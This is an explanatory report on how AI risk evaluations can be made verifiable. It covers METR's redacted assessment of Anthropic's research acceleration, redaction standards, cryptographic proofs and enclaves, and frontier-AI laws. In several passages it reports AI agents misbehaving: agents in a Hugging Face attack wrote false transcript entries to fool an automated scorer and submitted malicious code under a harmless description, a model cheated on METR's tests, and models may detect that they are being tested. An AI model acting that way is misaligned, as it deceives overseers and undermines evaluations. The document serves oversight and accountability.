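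In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not only their verdicts. Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, was writing in a personal capacity. In Cotra's view, outside scientists will have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but they should be able to read the evidence and disagree on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence would also make it easier to tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one, which matters while companies choose their own evaluators.

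Cotra also argues that the companies' main worry, that rivals could learn from what they publish, can be a reason to publish. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's work mainly from publications. If one company finds a good way to monitor its agents, the others can copy it only if they know how it works. The same worry may still be a reason to withhold a faster way to train models. The hard cases are facts that there is reason both to publish and to withhold, such as exactly how a company uses AI agents to speed up its experiments.

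### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research fell almost entirely within this overlap. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work between 12 August and 29 October, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and Anthropic did not offer them.

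The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the score rose in two periods:

acceleration = yearly growth since October 2025 ÷ yearly growth before October 2025

METR estimated that the latest year brought about 1.9 years' worth of progress at the old rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned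 to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI added about 0.8 and everything else about 0.2.

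These conclusions also rested on evidence that METR could not publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reported that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and mark where a finding depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods instead of more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

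| Question | What readers can see | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Did benchmark scores rise faster? | The estimate of 1.9 and how it changes under other assumptions | Scores for unreleased models, which no outsider can test again |
| Is overall progress about twice as fast? | METR's judgement and its range of 1.3 to 3 | Intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
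| How much is due to AI? | The guess of 80% and some remarks by staff | Part of the evidence for choosing between AI and other causes |
| Will progress soon hit an obstacle? | METR's general conclusion | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

Outsiders can check only part of the first row, because the finding depends on models they cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue for a single jump, when the first Mythos model appeared, and no lasting change in the rate. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The scores of unreleased models make that argument hard to sustain.

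Redaction can also give too much prominence to whatever is left. For example, one published figure comes from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but the figure is easy to repeat, and the better evidence is missing from the public version.

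Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it was allowed to publish only part of its argument and that the full argument is stronger. This may be right, but METR found much of the redacted evidence ambiguous, so seeing it might leave a reader less certain.

Redaction matters most when a result is close to an important threshold, as this one is. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether the pace of progress has doubled, and METR's range runs from well below double to well above it. If every plausible estimate had been under 1.2 times the earlier pace, readers would have lost little from heavy redaction.

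### The gap between "less than two" and "roughly two"

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows that a small difference between the public and private versions of a report can matter. The public version said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

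The public statement accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess but left out its uncertainty, which was the most useful part with the threshold at two. Disclosing that Anthropic was unsure which side of the threshold it was on could not have helped a competitor train a better model.

A list of redactions would not reveal every omission either. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to redact, and readers know about the check only because METR disclosed it.

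### METR's four criteria

When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it also reviewed what the company had cut from the public version. METR used four criteria, which it had first applied to the pilot report in 2025:

1. Scope: what kind of material did the company remove, and how much?
2. Justification: are the publicly stated reasons right?
3. Balance: do the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
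4. Materiality: do the cuts bear on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

Anthropic made five redactions. It labelled four as protecting intellectual property, and METR broadly agreed, though one of the four contained only commercially sensitive information. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety", which METR thought should have read "public safety and operational security". METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought the company could have released some information from one of them with little harm. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

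This is a good model because METR could disagree with a label or part of a cut without revealing the contents. But the fourth criterion is too narrow, because it covers only cuts that matter to METR's disagreements with the company, and a reader also needs to know when METR agrees because of something hidden. METR dealt with this separately by marking where redacted passages or private correspondence had informed its opinions.

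The criteria also apply only to passages that a company has written and then removed, so a report with no redactions can be harder to check than one with several if it leaves out more of the underlying evidence. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 section on automated research and found no specific redactions to comment on, but the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites and a staff survey, which it only summarised. METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying material was appropriate.

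In November, Anthropic redacted METR's report rather than its own. By the four criteria, those cuts look much harder to defend than the ones in March. Anthropic's stated reason was plausible, but the cuts were extensive and removed material central to the conclusions. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so an evaluator's mild language doesn't prove that the cuts were minor.

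Evaluators have become better at disclosing redactions. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in an online comment. They were details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of them had affected METR's conclusions or tone. By late 2026, METR was putting such a statement at the top of its reports.

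### What companies and evaluators agreed

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence". On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over publication. The sources said the companies feared that embedded evaluators' staff would take secrets to competitors. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

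Both measures would protect secrets, but an employee is less likely to describe a problem candidly with a colleague from another department in the room. Banning evaluators from working at two companies would also make it harder to compare the companies, and would worsen the shortage of qualified evaluators.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and publication, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and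 that evaluators could say when the cuts were large. Anthropic itself therefore confirmed that some evaluators needed its approval to publish, so the evidence for this is not limited to the anonymous account.

The terms now differ considerably:

| Arrangement | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|
| METR's October 2026 review for Anthropic | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part |
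| METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| Anthropic and evaluators new to it | Anthropic reviews and approves reports |
| OpenAI and its embedded assessors | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| AI Evaluator Forum's proposal | The company can redact only to protect critical interests on the five listed grounds, within a limited time |

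A company's veto can influence what an evaluator writes even if the company never uses it. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their October review knowing that Anthropic could block it. They reported that Anthropic made no redactions and that its comments did not change their conclusions.

Replacing the company's veto with a right of redaction is progress, because the company can no longer suppress a conclusion. But it can still redact the evidence for one, as happened in November. OpenAI's terms can be more restrictive on particular subjects. For example, Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about OpenAI's internal models, even if they contain no secrets.

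An evaluator can apparently adopt the Forum's AEF-1 standard and still leave a company a good deal of control over what the public reads. The Forum's letter links to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* as an early case of the standard's adoption, but that exercise let companies block the publication of non-public information and withdraw in secret.

The letter is stricter, but it might not have changed the November report much. Intellectual property is one of its five grounds for redaction, and Anthropic would presumably have cited it for most of the cuts. The argument would then have been about whether each cut protected a "critical" interest, and the letter does not say who should decide. The letter limits how long the redaction process can take, which stops a company from delaying a report for months, but it doesn't require the redactions to expire. They probably should, because the field moves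 so fast that many details of a training run will be of little use to competitors after a year or two.

### One version for the public and one for the regulator

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report within three months of receiving it. They may first remove material that could disclose confidential information, create significant security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. If they do, they must send the complete report to the European Commission and their national regulator, with their reasons for the removals.

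The public may see no more than it would under a voluntary arrangement, since the platform decides what to redact and "confidential information" is a broad term. But a platform that redacts an embarrassing finding as a trade secret has to explain why to the regulator, which can read the finding. The regulator can also act on evidence that is never published.

Anthropic is now in a dispute over whether anyone should have that role for METR's assessment. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to the company about the report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and declined to give the committee the unredacted version, saying that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White also said that Anthropic broadly agreed with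 METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard for others to verify.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that a case for withholding material from publication "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". This seems right, because White's stated reason was that other developers could benefit, and the committee's MPs don't train models. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, which is a reason for strict handling rather than refusal, such as letting one or two people read the report in a locked room.

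Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies put competition ahead of public safety. This criticism is a little harsh, since Anthropic volunteered for the assessment and gave METR more access than METR had expected. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but would accept them in order to have the report. Mowshowitz also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give lawmakers the evidence without requiring the company to publish it.

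### The parts of a workable disclosure

An evaluator can publish a useful report even when much of the evidence has to stay secret, if the report includes the following:

- **The conclusion**, in the evaluator's own words, next to the claim or threshold that it concerns.
- **Confidence.** A range is a good start. The evaluator could also give two estimates, one based on everything it saw and one based only on what readers can see. The difference would show how much the secret evidence matters without revealing what it is.
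- **Scope**, including any question that the company or the evaluator dropped along the way, and why.
- **Access**: what the evaluator saw, what it asked for and what the company refused.
- **A list of redactions**, with the kind of material, the ground for removing it, its importance to the conclusion, and a date when the company will reconsider.
- **Dissent.** METR's team was not unanimous about the pace of progress at Anthropic. Readers should learn how many people disagreed and in which direction, and where the company's own staff disagree with the evaluator.
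- **A second reader** who sees everything and works for neither the company nor the evaluator.

The second reader needs to check that the list of redactions is complete, that the reason given for each one applies, and that the redacted evidence supports the conclusion, then publish the findings in a page or two. This does not require repeating the assessment. A parliamentary committee has the authority to request this check, but few of its members could judge an estimate of algorithmic progress, so it would need a technical adviser. The UK's AI Security Institute has people who could do the work, but it also collaborates with Anthropic on the safety of the company's models and would have to disclose that too.

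## Proving a result without revealing the model or the test

A second reader can vouch for secret evidence, but the public has to trust that reader. Cryptography can reduce the trust needed for facts that a computer can calculate, such as an unreleased model's score on a secret test.

### Commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single weight in a model file gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer can publish the hash of a model's weights today and show the file to an inspector next year. If the inspector computes the same hash, the developer has not swapped the file.

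A hash function turns a secret file into a hash, and outsiders have to trust only that function. If the secret is short, such as the answers to a small multiple-choice test, an outsider could hash guesses until one matched. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing it prevents this.

A commitment doesn't show what the file does, or even that anyone uses it. The other three tools connect the committed file to a computation.

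### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The model and the test go in encrypted. The result comes out with an attestation, a statement of which software ran, signed with a key that nobody can extract from the chip. Anyone can check whether the attestation matches the software both sides approved.

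Both sides have to trust the maker of the hardware. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), this means trusting the maker's master keys, its built-in software, and the chip's resistance to attackers who infer secrets from traces such as timing. Researchers have broken enclaves before. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests running an audit on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But every enclave would then hold the model and the test, so breaking any one of them would leak both.

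### Secure computation between two parties

Secure computation lets two parties compute an agreed result from their secret inputs while revealing only that result, and it doesn't need a sealed chip. For example, two millionaires can use it to find out which of them is richer without revealing what they own.

One method splits every secret number into two random-looking shares. To hide the number 7, a developer could keep a random number, say 103, and send the evaluator −96. The evaluator learns nothing from −96 alone. Each side can add up its own shares, and combining the two totals gives the right sum. Multiplication is harder because the two sides have to exchange messages, and a large language model does billions of multiplications for every token it writes.

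With cryptography, both sides rely on mathematics instead of a chip maker. In the simplest versions, they must also trust each other to follow the procedure, and protection against cheating adds overhead. *TRUCE*, which describes a private benchmarking system, calls the system's overhead "negligible" with enclaves but only "tractable" with cryptography. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google, argued that some private computations were still infeasible with cryptography alone.

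### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. For a language model, the proof is a file generated from the secret weights, a prompt and a reply. A checker can use it to verify that the committed weights produced that reply.

The prover records every step of the calculation and encodes the record so that one false step would change a large part of it. The prover then commits to the encoded record and has to open it at random places it could not predict. A false record almost certainly fails, and added randomness stops the opened places from revealing the weights. The checker has to trust the mathematics and the checking software, but not the developer or a chip maker.

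A zero-knowledge proof can hide a model's weights from the evaluator, but by itself it can't hide the test from the developer, which is a serious drawback when the test must stay secret. Whoever makes the proof has to know everything that goes into the calculation, so a developer that proves its model's answers must first see the questions.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator has 500 secret questions about growing dangerous viruses, and a developer has secret weights. The public should learn only the score and that both sides used what they had committed to. An enclave is the most practical choice today. The following steps add commitments to the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues:

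1. The two sides agree on a program that will put the questions to the model and mark the answers. They also agree how often it may run and what it may release.
2. Each side adds a random number to its own file and publishes the hash. They publish the program's hash too.
3. The enclave starts, creates an encryption key and issues an attestation that covers both the program and the key. Both sides check this before sending anything.
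4. Each side encrypts its file for the enclave and uploads it. The enclave hashes both files and stops if either hash differs from the published one.
5. The program runs with no connection to the internet. Say the model gets 140 questions right.
6. The enclave releases "140 out of 500" with a signed statement containing the three hashes, which goes into a public log. It then erases its memory.

Anyone can now check the signature and compare the hashes with those from step 2. A whole-number score from 0 to 500 carries at most log₂(501) bits of information, or about nine, so one run reveals very little about the model or the test. Many runs could reveal much more. For example, a developer that submitted hundreds of slightly different models might work out which kinds of answers score well, so the two sides limit the number of runs in advance.

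The public can't tell whether the questions were good. The evaluator could later show them in confidence to an outside biologist, who would check them against the published hash before judging their quality.

The score also applies only to the weights loaded into the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues deal with this by running the public service in an enclave too, which starts only if its weights match the audited ones. That doesn't quite work for tests of dangerous abilities, because they need a version of the model without safeguards, and its hash will differ from the product's. An enclave could make that version and attest that it came from the product's weights, but the attestation wouldn't show whether removing the safeguards had brought out everything the model could do.

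### Trials with enclaves

The first trial for AI safety testing was very small. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the nonprofit, which makes software for computing on other people's private data, worked with staff from Anthropic and AISI in 2024. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a public biology dataset. Loading the files and running the test took 1 minute 11 seconds, according to MINT Research. The trial showed that the parts worked together, but it involved no real secrets because the model and data were already public.

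In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues built a fuller prototype on Amazon's enclaves. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks through Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to fit in the available memory. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) running the uncompressed model produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000. At those rates, 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about three days and cost $29 in the enclave, compared with 41 minutes and $0.60 on the GPU.

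Most of that gap arose because Amazon's enclaves had no GPU, so the model had to run on ordinary processors. On the same number of processor cores, the enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, though it needed a machine that cost twice as much to rent. Compression also lowered the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. An attestation can prove that a compressed model came from the original, but it can't prove that the two behave alike.

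By 2026 enclaves could use GPUs. In August, Google DeepMind announced a double-blind evaluation, run in an enclave, of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it the first such test of a proprietary frontier-class model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by Miles Brundage, tested the model with unused safety prompts from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

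The difficult part was approving the software. Google did not want to show all the code that runs Gemini, but an evaluator who can't read the code can't be sure that it won't copy the prompts. The plan was to break the code into small pieces and let the hidden ones call only approved functions, none of which could reach the network. Rebuilding all of Gemini's code this way proved too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted some proprietary code that nobody outside Google could inspect.

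Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation, so the evaluators still had to trust Google. This matters more for a test that Google might want to pass than for a low-stakes pilot.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026), the partners' technical report, puts the enclave's computing overhead below 5%, according to MINT Research, but the figure comes from earlier measurements by the chip maker Nvidia. The main expense was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. The model fitted on one GPU, and the partners next aim to protect clusters of GPUs, which the largest models need.

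AVERI decrypted and graded the responses itself, then reported to Google in confidence, so the public did not learn any score. The trial protected both the model and the test, but it did not attempt the last step of the worked example, publishing an attested result.

### Proving which model replied

Zero-knowledge proofs have improved faster than enclaves. Researchers first used them to prove the results of small image-recognition networks. By 2024, the zkLLM system could prove the output of language models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best of these proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary use and infeasible for large models.

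Nine months later, Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, which proves that replies came from Llama 4 Maverick, a public model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users need such proofs to tell whether a routing service has substituted a cheaper model or an attacker has altered the reply. An evaluator has the same problem with the model it tests. The proofs address the trick in Goyal and colleagues' experiments, where a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input.

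*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 72 to 94 times per GPU compared with running the same model normally. One commitment to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads.

Two other systems appeared the same month and made different compromises:

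| System | Model in the trial | What a proof covers | Proving time and proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | By default, one token | About 110 tokens a second; 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | The whole reply | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens; 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion | Random samples of the calculation | 450 seconds; 8 MiB | Yes |

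Proving one token is enough for a multiple-choice question whose answer is a single letter. If each of the 500 virus questions filled FlashProve's window of 1,024 tokens, one GPU would take about 80 minutes to prove all the answers. The developer would see the questions, however, so the evaluator could never safely use them again. For longer replies, FlashProve has an optional check of every token, but Solberg (2026) points out that this check is looser. It also doesn't check the random choices that chatbots normally make between likely words, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short. Solberg's rival system, Sable, handles both problems, but it would leak secret weights after about 20,000 proofs.

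FlashProve and Sable also prove results about a slightly different model from the one companies normally run. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, and their results can change with the hardware or the number of requests being handled at once. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so both systems use a whole-number version of the model. FlashProve's version ranked a different next token first than the ordinary model did at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. A company could remove this mismatch by serving the whole-number version to its customers.

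Song tries to avoid this by checking samples of the ordinary calculation and allowing for rounding. But at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit from 50% to 10% takes more than six times as many samples.

Software mistakes are also a risk. Anthropic's team verified FlashProve's protocol using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. According to Pogorelec, the team does not guarantee that its paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

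### What a proof leaves open

Even a flawless proof shows only that someone did a particular computation. Song notes that it shows the prover has a valid record of the calculation, but not which machine did the work. It also can't show that the developer has no other model. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model, so perfect proofs about every model that OpenAI sold would have revealed nothing about that model.

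A sealed test can also make a bad measurement harder to notice. METR found that cheating had distorted its results for GPT-5.6 Sol by examining what the model did. If an enclave had released only the score, its signature would have been valid, but nothing would have revealed the cheating. An evaluator should therefore insist on seeing the model's responses, as AVERI did, even if the public sees only a score. Keeping the questions secret also doesn't prevent the model from detecting that it is being tested.

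*Auditor in a box* separates the technical problems of such systems from process problems, such as how two parties agree on what the box should do and what happens when it is wrong. Process problems remain however secure the box is. For example, if a marking program wrongly rejects correct answers, someone has to notice and both sides have to agree on a correction, but the developer may prefer the lower score that the error produces.

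Companies can use commitments to protect records of their own conduct. For instance, publishing a hash of their logs every day would reveal later editing. It would not reveal entries that were false when written, as some in the Hugging Face incident probably were. To find out why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, an investigator would have to ask them.

These tools would help most with narrow numerical claims that outsiders can't currently check. For example, METR's November report relied on benchmark scores of Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic could have an enclave attest to those scores without releasing the models or the questions. The tools would help less with METR's conclusion that AI caused most of the acceleration, because it depends on judgement and other people can check it only if they are allowed to see the evidence.

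## What the law requires developers to have checked and to disclose

Until recently, outsiders could examine a developer's evidence only if the developer agreed. California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws that remove part of that choice, and the European Union has a code of practice that in some ways goes further. The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements. These approaches differ mainly in who must do the checking, what standard they check against, who sees the result, and what penalty a developer faces.

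| Rules | Who checks | Against what | Who sees the result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer | Its own published framework | The public sees summaries; the state also gets confidential ones on internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | Its own published framework | As in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
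| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | The developer and an independent auditor | The act and the developer's framework | The public and the state see a redacted audit report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | The developer and, with two exceptions, external evaluators | The code's rules for testing | The EU's AI Office sees an unredacted report | Enforcement under the EU's AI Act |
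| White House accord, voluntary | An auditor the company hires | The company's internal standards | A committee of the company's board | None |

The state laws apply mainly to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

### A plan the developer writes itself

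California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 before signing SB 53 in September 2025, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, lists ten subjects that the framework must address, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights, risks from internal use, and the developer's approach to using third parties to assess risks. The law does not require developers to use third parties. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part.

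METR's *Frontier AI regulations* points out that the commitments in the framework are legally binding. This improves on a voluntary policy, but it gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. A developer that promises to test for a danger every month breaks the law if it misses a month, but it would almost never break the law if it had promised only to test "as appropriate". The maximum fine is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

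California nearly required audits as well. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists what legislators cut to satisfy the bill's opponents, including a requirement for independent audits from 2030, a maximum fine of $10 million, public disclosure of risk assessments for models used internally, and the reporting of some kinds of incident that had caused no harm. At least one change made the bill stricter. An earlier analysis by the same committee describes a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the final law lowers the casualty threshold to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

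New York then based its law on California's. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the state's own bill with text nearly identical to California's, and that legislators negotiated some stronger terms back in. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, to carry out the law. The office can write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements. This may prove the most important difference from California, because New York can ask for more information as the technology changes without passing another law.

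### An auditor every year

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, which include following its own framework. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, explain any material failures, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.

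This audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a dangerous model could pass if the framework set the thresholds high enough. The audit could still catch serious failures, such as the missing filters in Anthropic's contractor chats, if the framework had promised those filters.

The act deals with some of the problems evaluators have had under voluntary arrangements. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The fee cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other, a term the act does not define. This rule would presumably stop Anthropic from hiring Goodfire as its auditor while it holds a stake in Goodfire, but it is unclear whether a large commercial partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would count. The developer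 still chooses and pays its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment.

A developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Some control over copies is reasonable, but an auditor who can't take notes would have trouble defending a critical finding months later.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to the state. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy permits. Unlike the EU's rules for large online platforms, the act gives officials no right to the full report. It exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests, though, so legislators evidently expected that officials might obtain one. But if a developer redacted an embarrassing finding as a trade secret, officials might never read it. The act also sets no deadline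 for the auditor to finish.

### Europe's tests and the two exceptions

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models. Companies can meet these duties by following the Act's Code of Practice or by other means, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission could begin enforcing the duties on 2 August 2026, with measures such as demanding access to a model or recalling it.

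A company that signs the code agrees to have both its own staff and independent external evaluators test its models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The external evaluation is closer to a safety test than Illinois's audit is, because evaluators examine what the model can do. They should get adequate time (the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests) and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The company may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission.

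The company sends its own report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for AI, redacted only where national security law requires it. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge for themselves what a score means. The experts who led the drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, since it needs enough people to read these reports.

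A company can skip external evaluation of a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks it has already found acceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm. This exemption is sensible for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, but less safe when the benchmarks have saturated and would miss a gain in ability. Models already on the market when the code came out can serve as the reference, so the older model may never have had an external evaluation.

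The other exception is for a company that looks for a qualified evaluator and finds none. A public call open for 20 business days is one acceptable way to search. A company that uses this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. With so few evaluators available, some exception was probably unavoidable. But the company writes the call and judges the applicants, so the AI Office will have to check whether the terms deter good evaluators.

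### What counts as an incident

All three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. California requires a report within 15 days of discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that an incident has occurred. The definition covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
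- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

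A developer would therefore not have to tell the state that someone had stolen a frontier model's weights unless somebody got hurt. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a wider definition that includes thefts causing only property damage, but that definition does not apply to developers' reports.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack. Only California's law, SB 53, was in force. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the clause on deception could apply. Goyal and colleagues write that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting, because SB 53 covers only death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour "outside of an evaluation". But their paraphrase omits that the evaluation must be "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company,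 so the fact that the attack began in a test does not settle whether OpenAI had to report it.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine the clause in more detail and conclude only that OpenAI "arguably" had no duty to report. They wrote in July, before outsiders knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The outside investigation later found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, which makes deception easier to argue. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and a court might not regard a scorer as part of OpenAI's controls or monitoring. The clause also covers only deception of the developer, so it does not cover an agent's deception of Hugging Face when it submitted malicious code there with a harmless-looking description.

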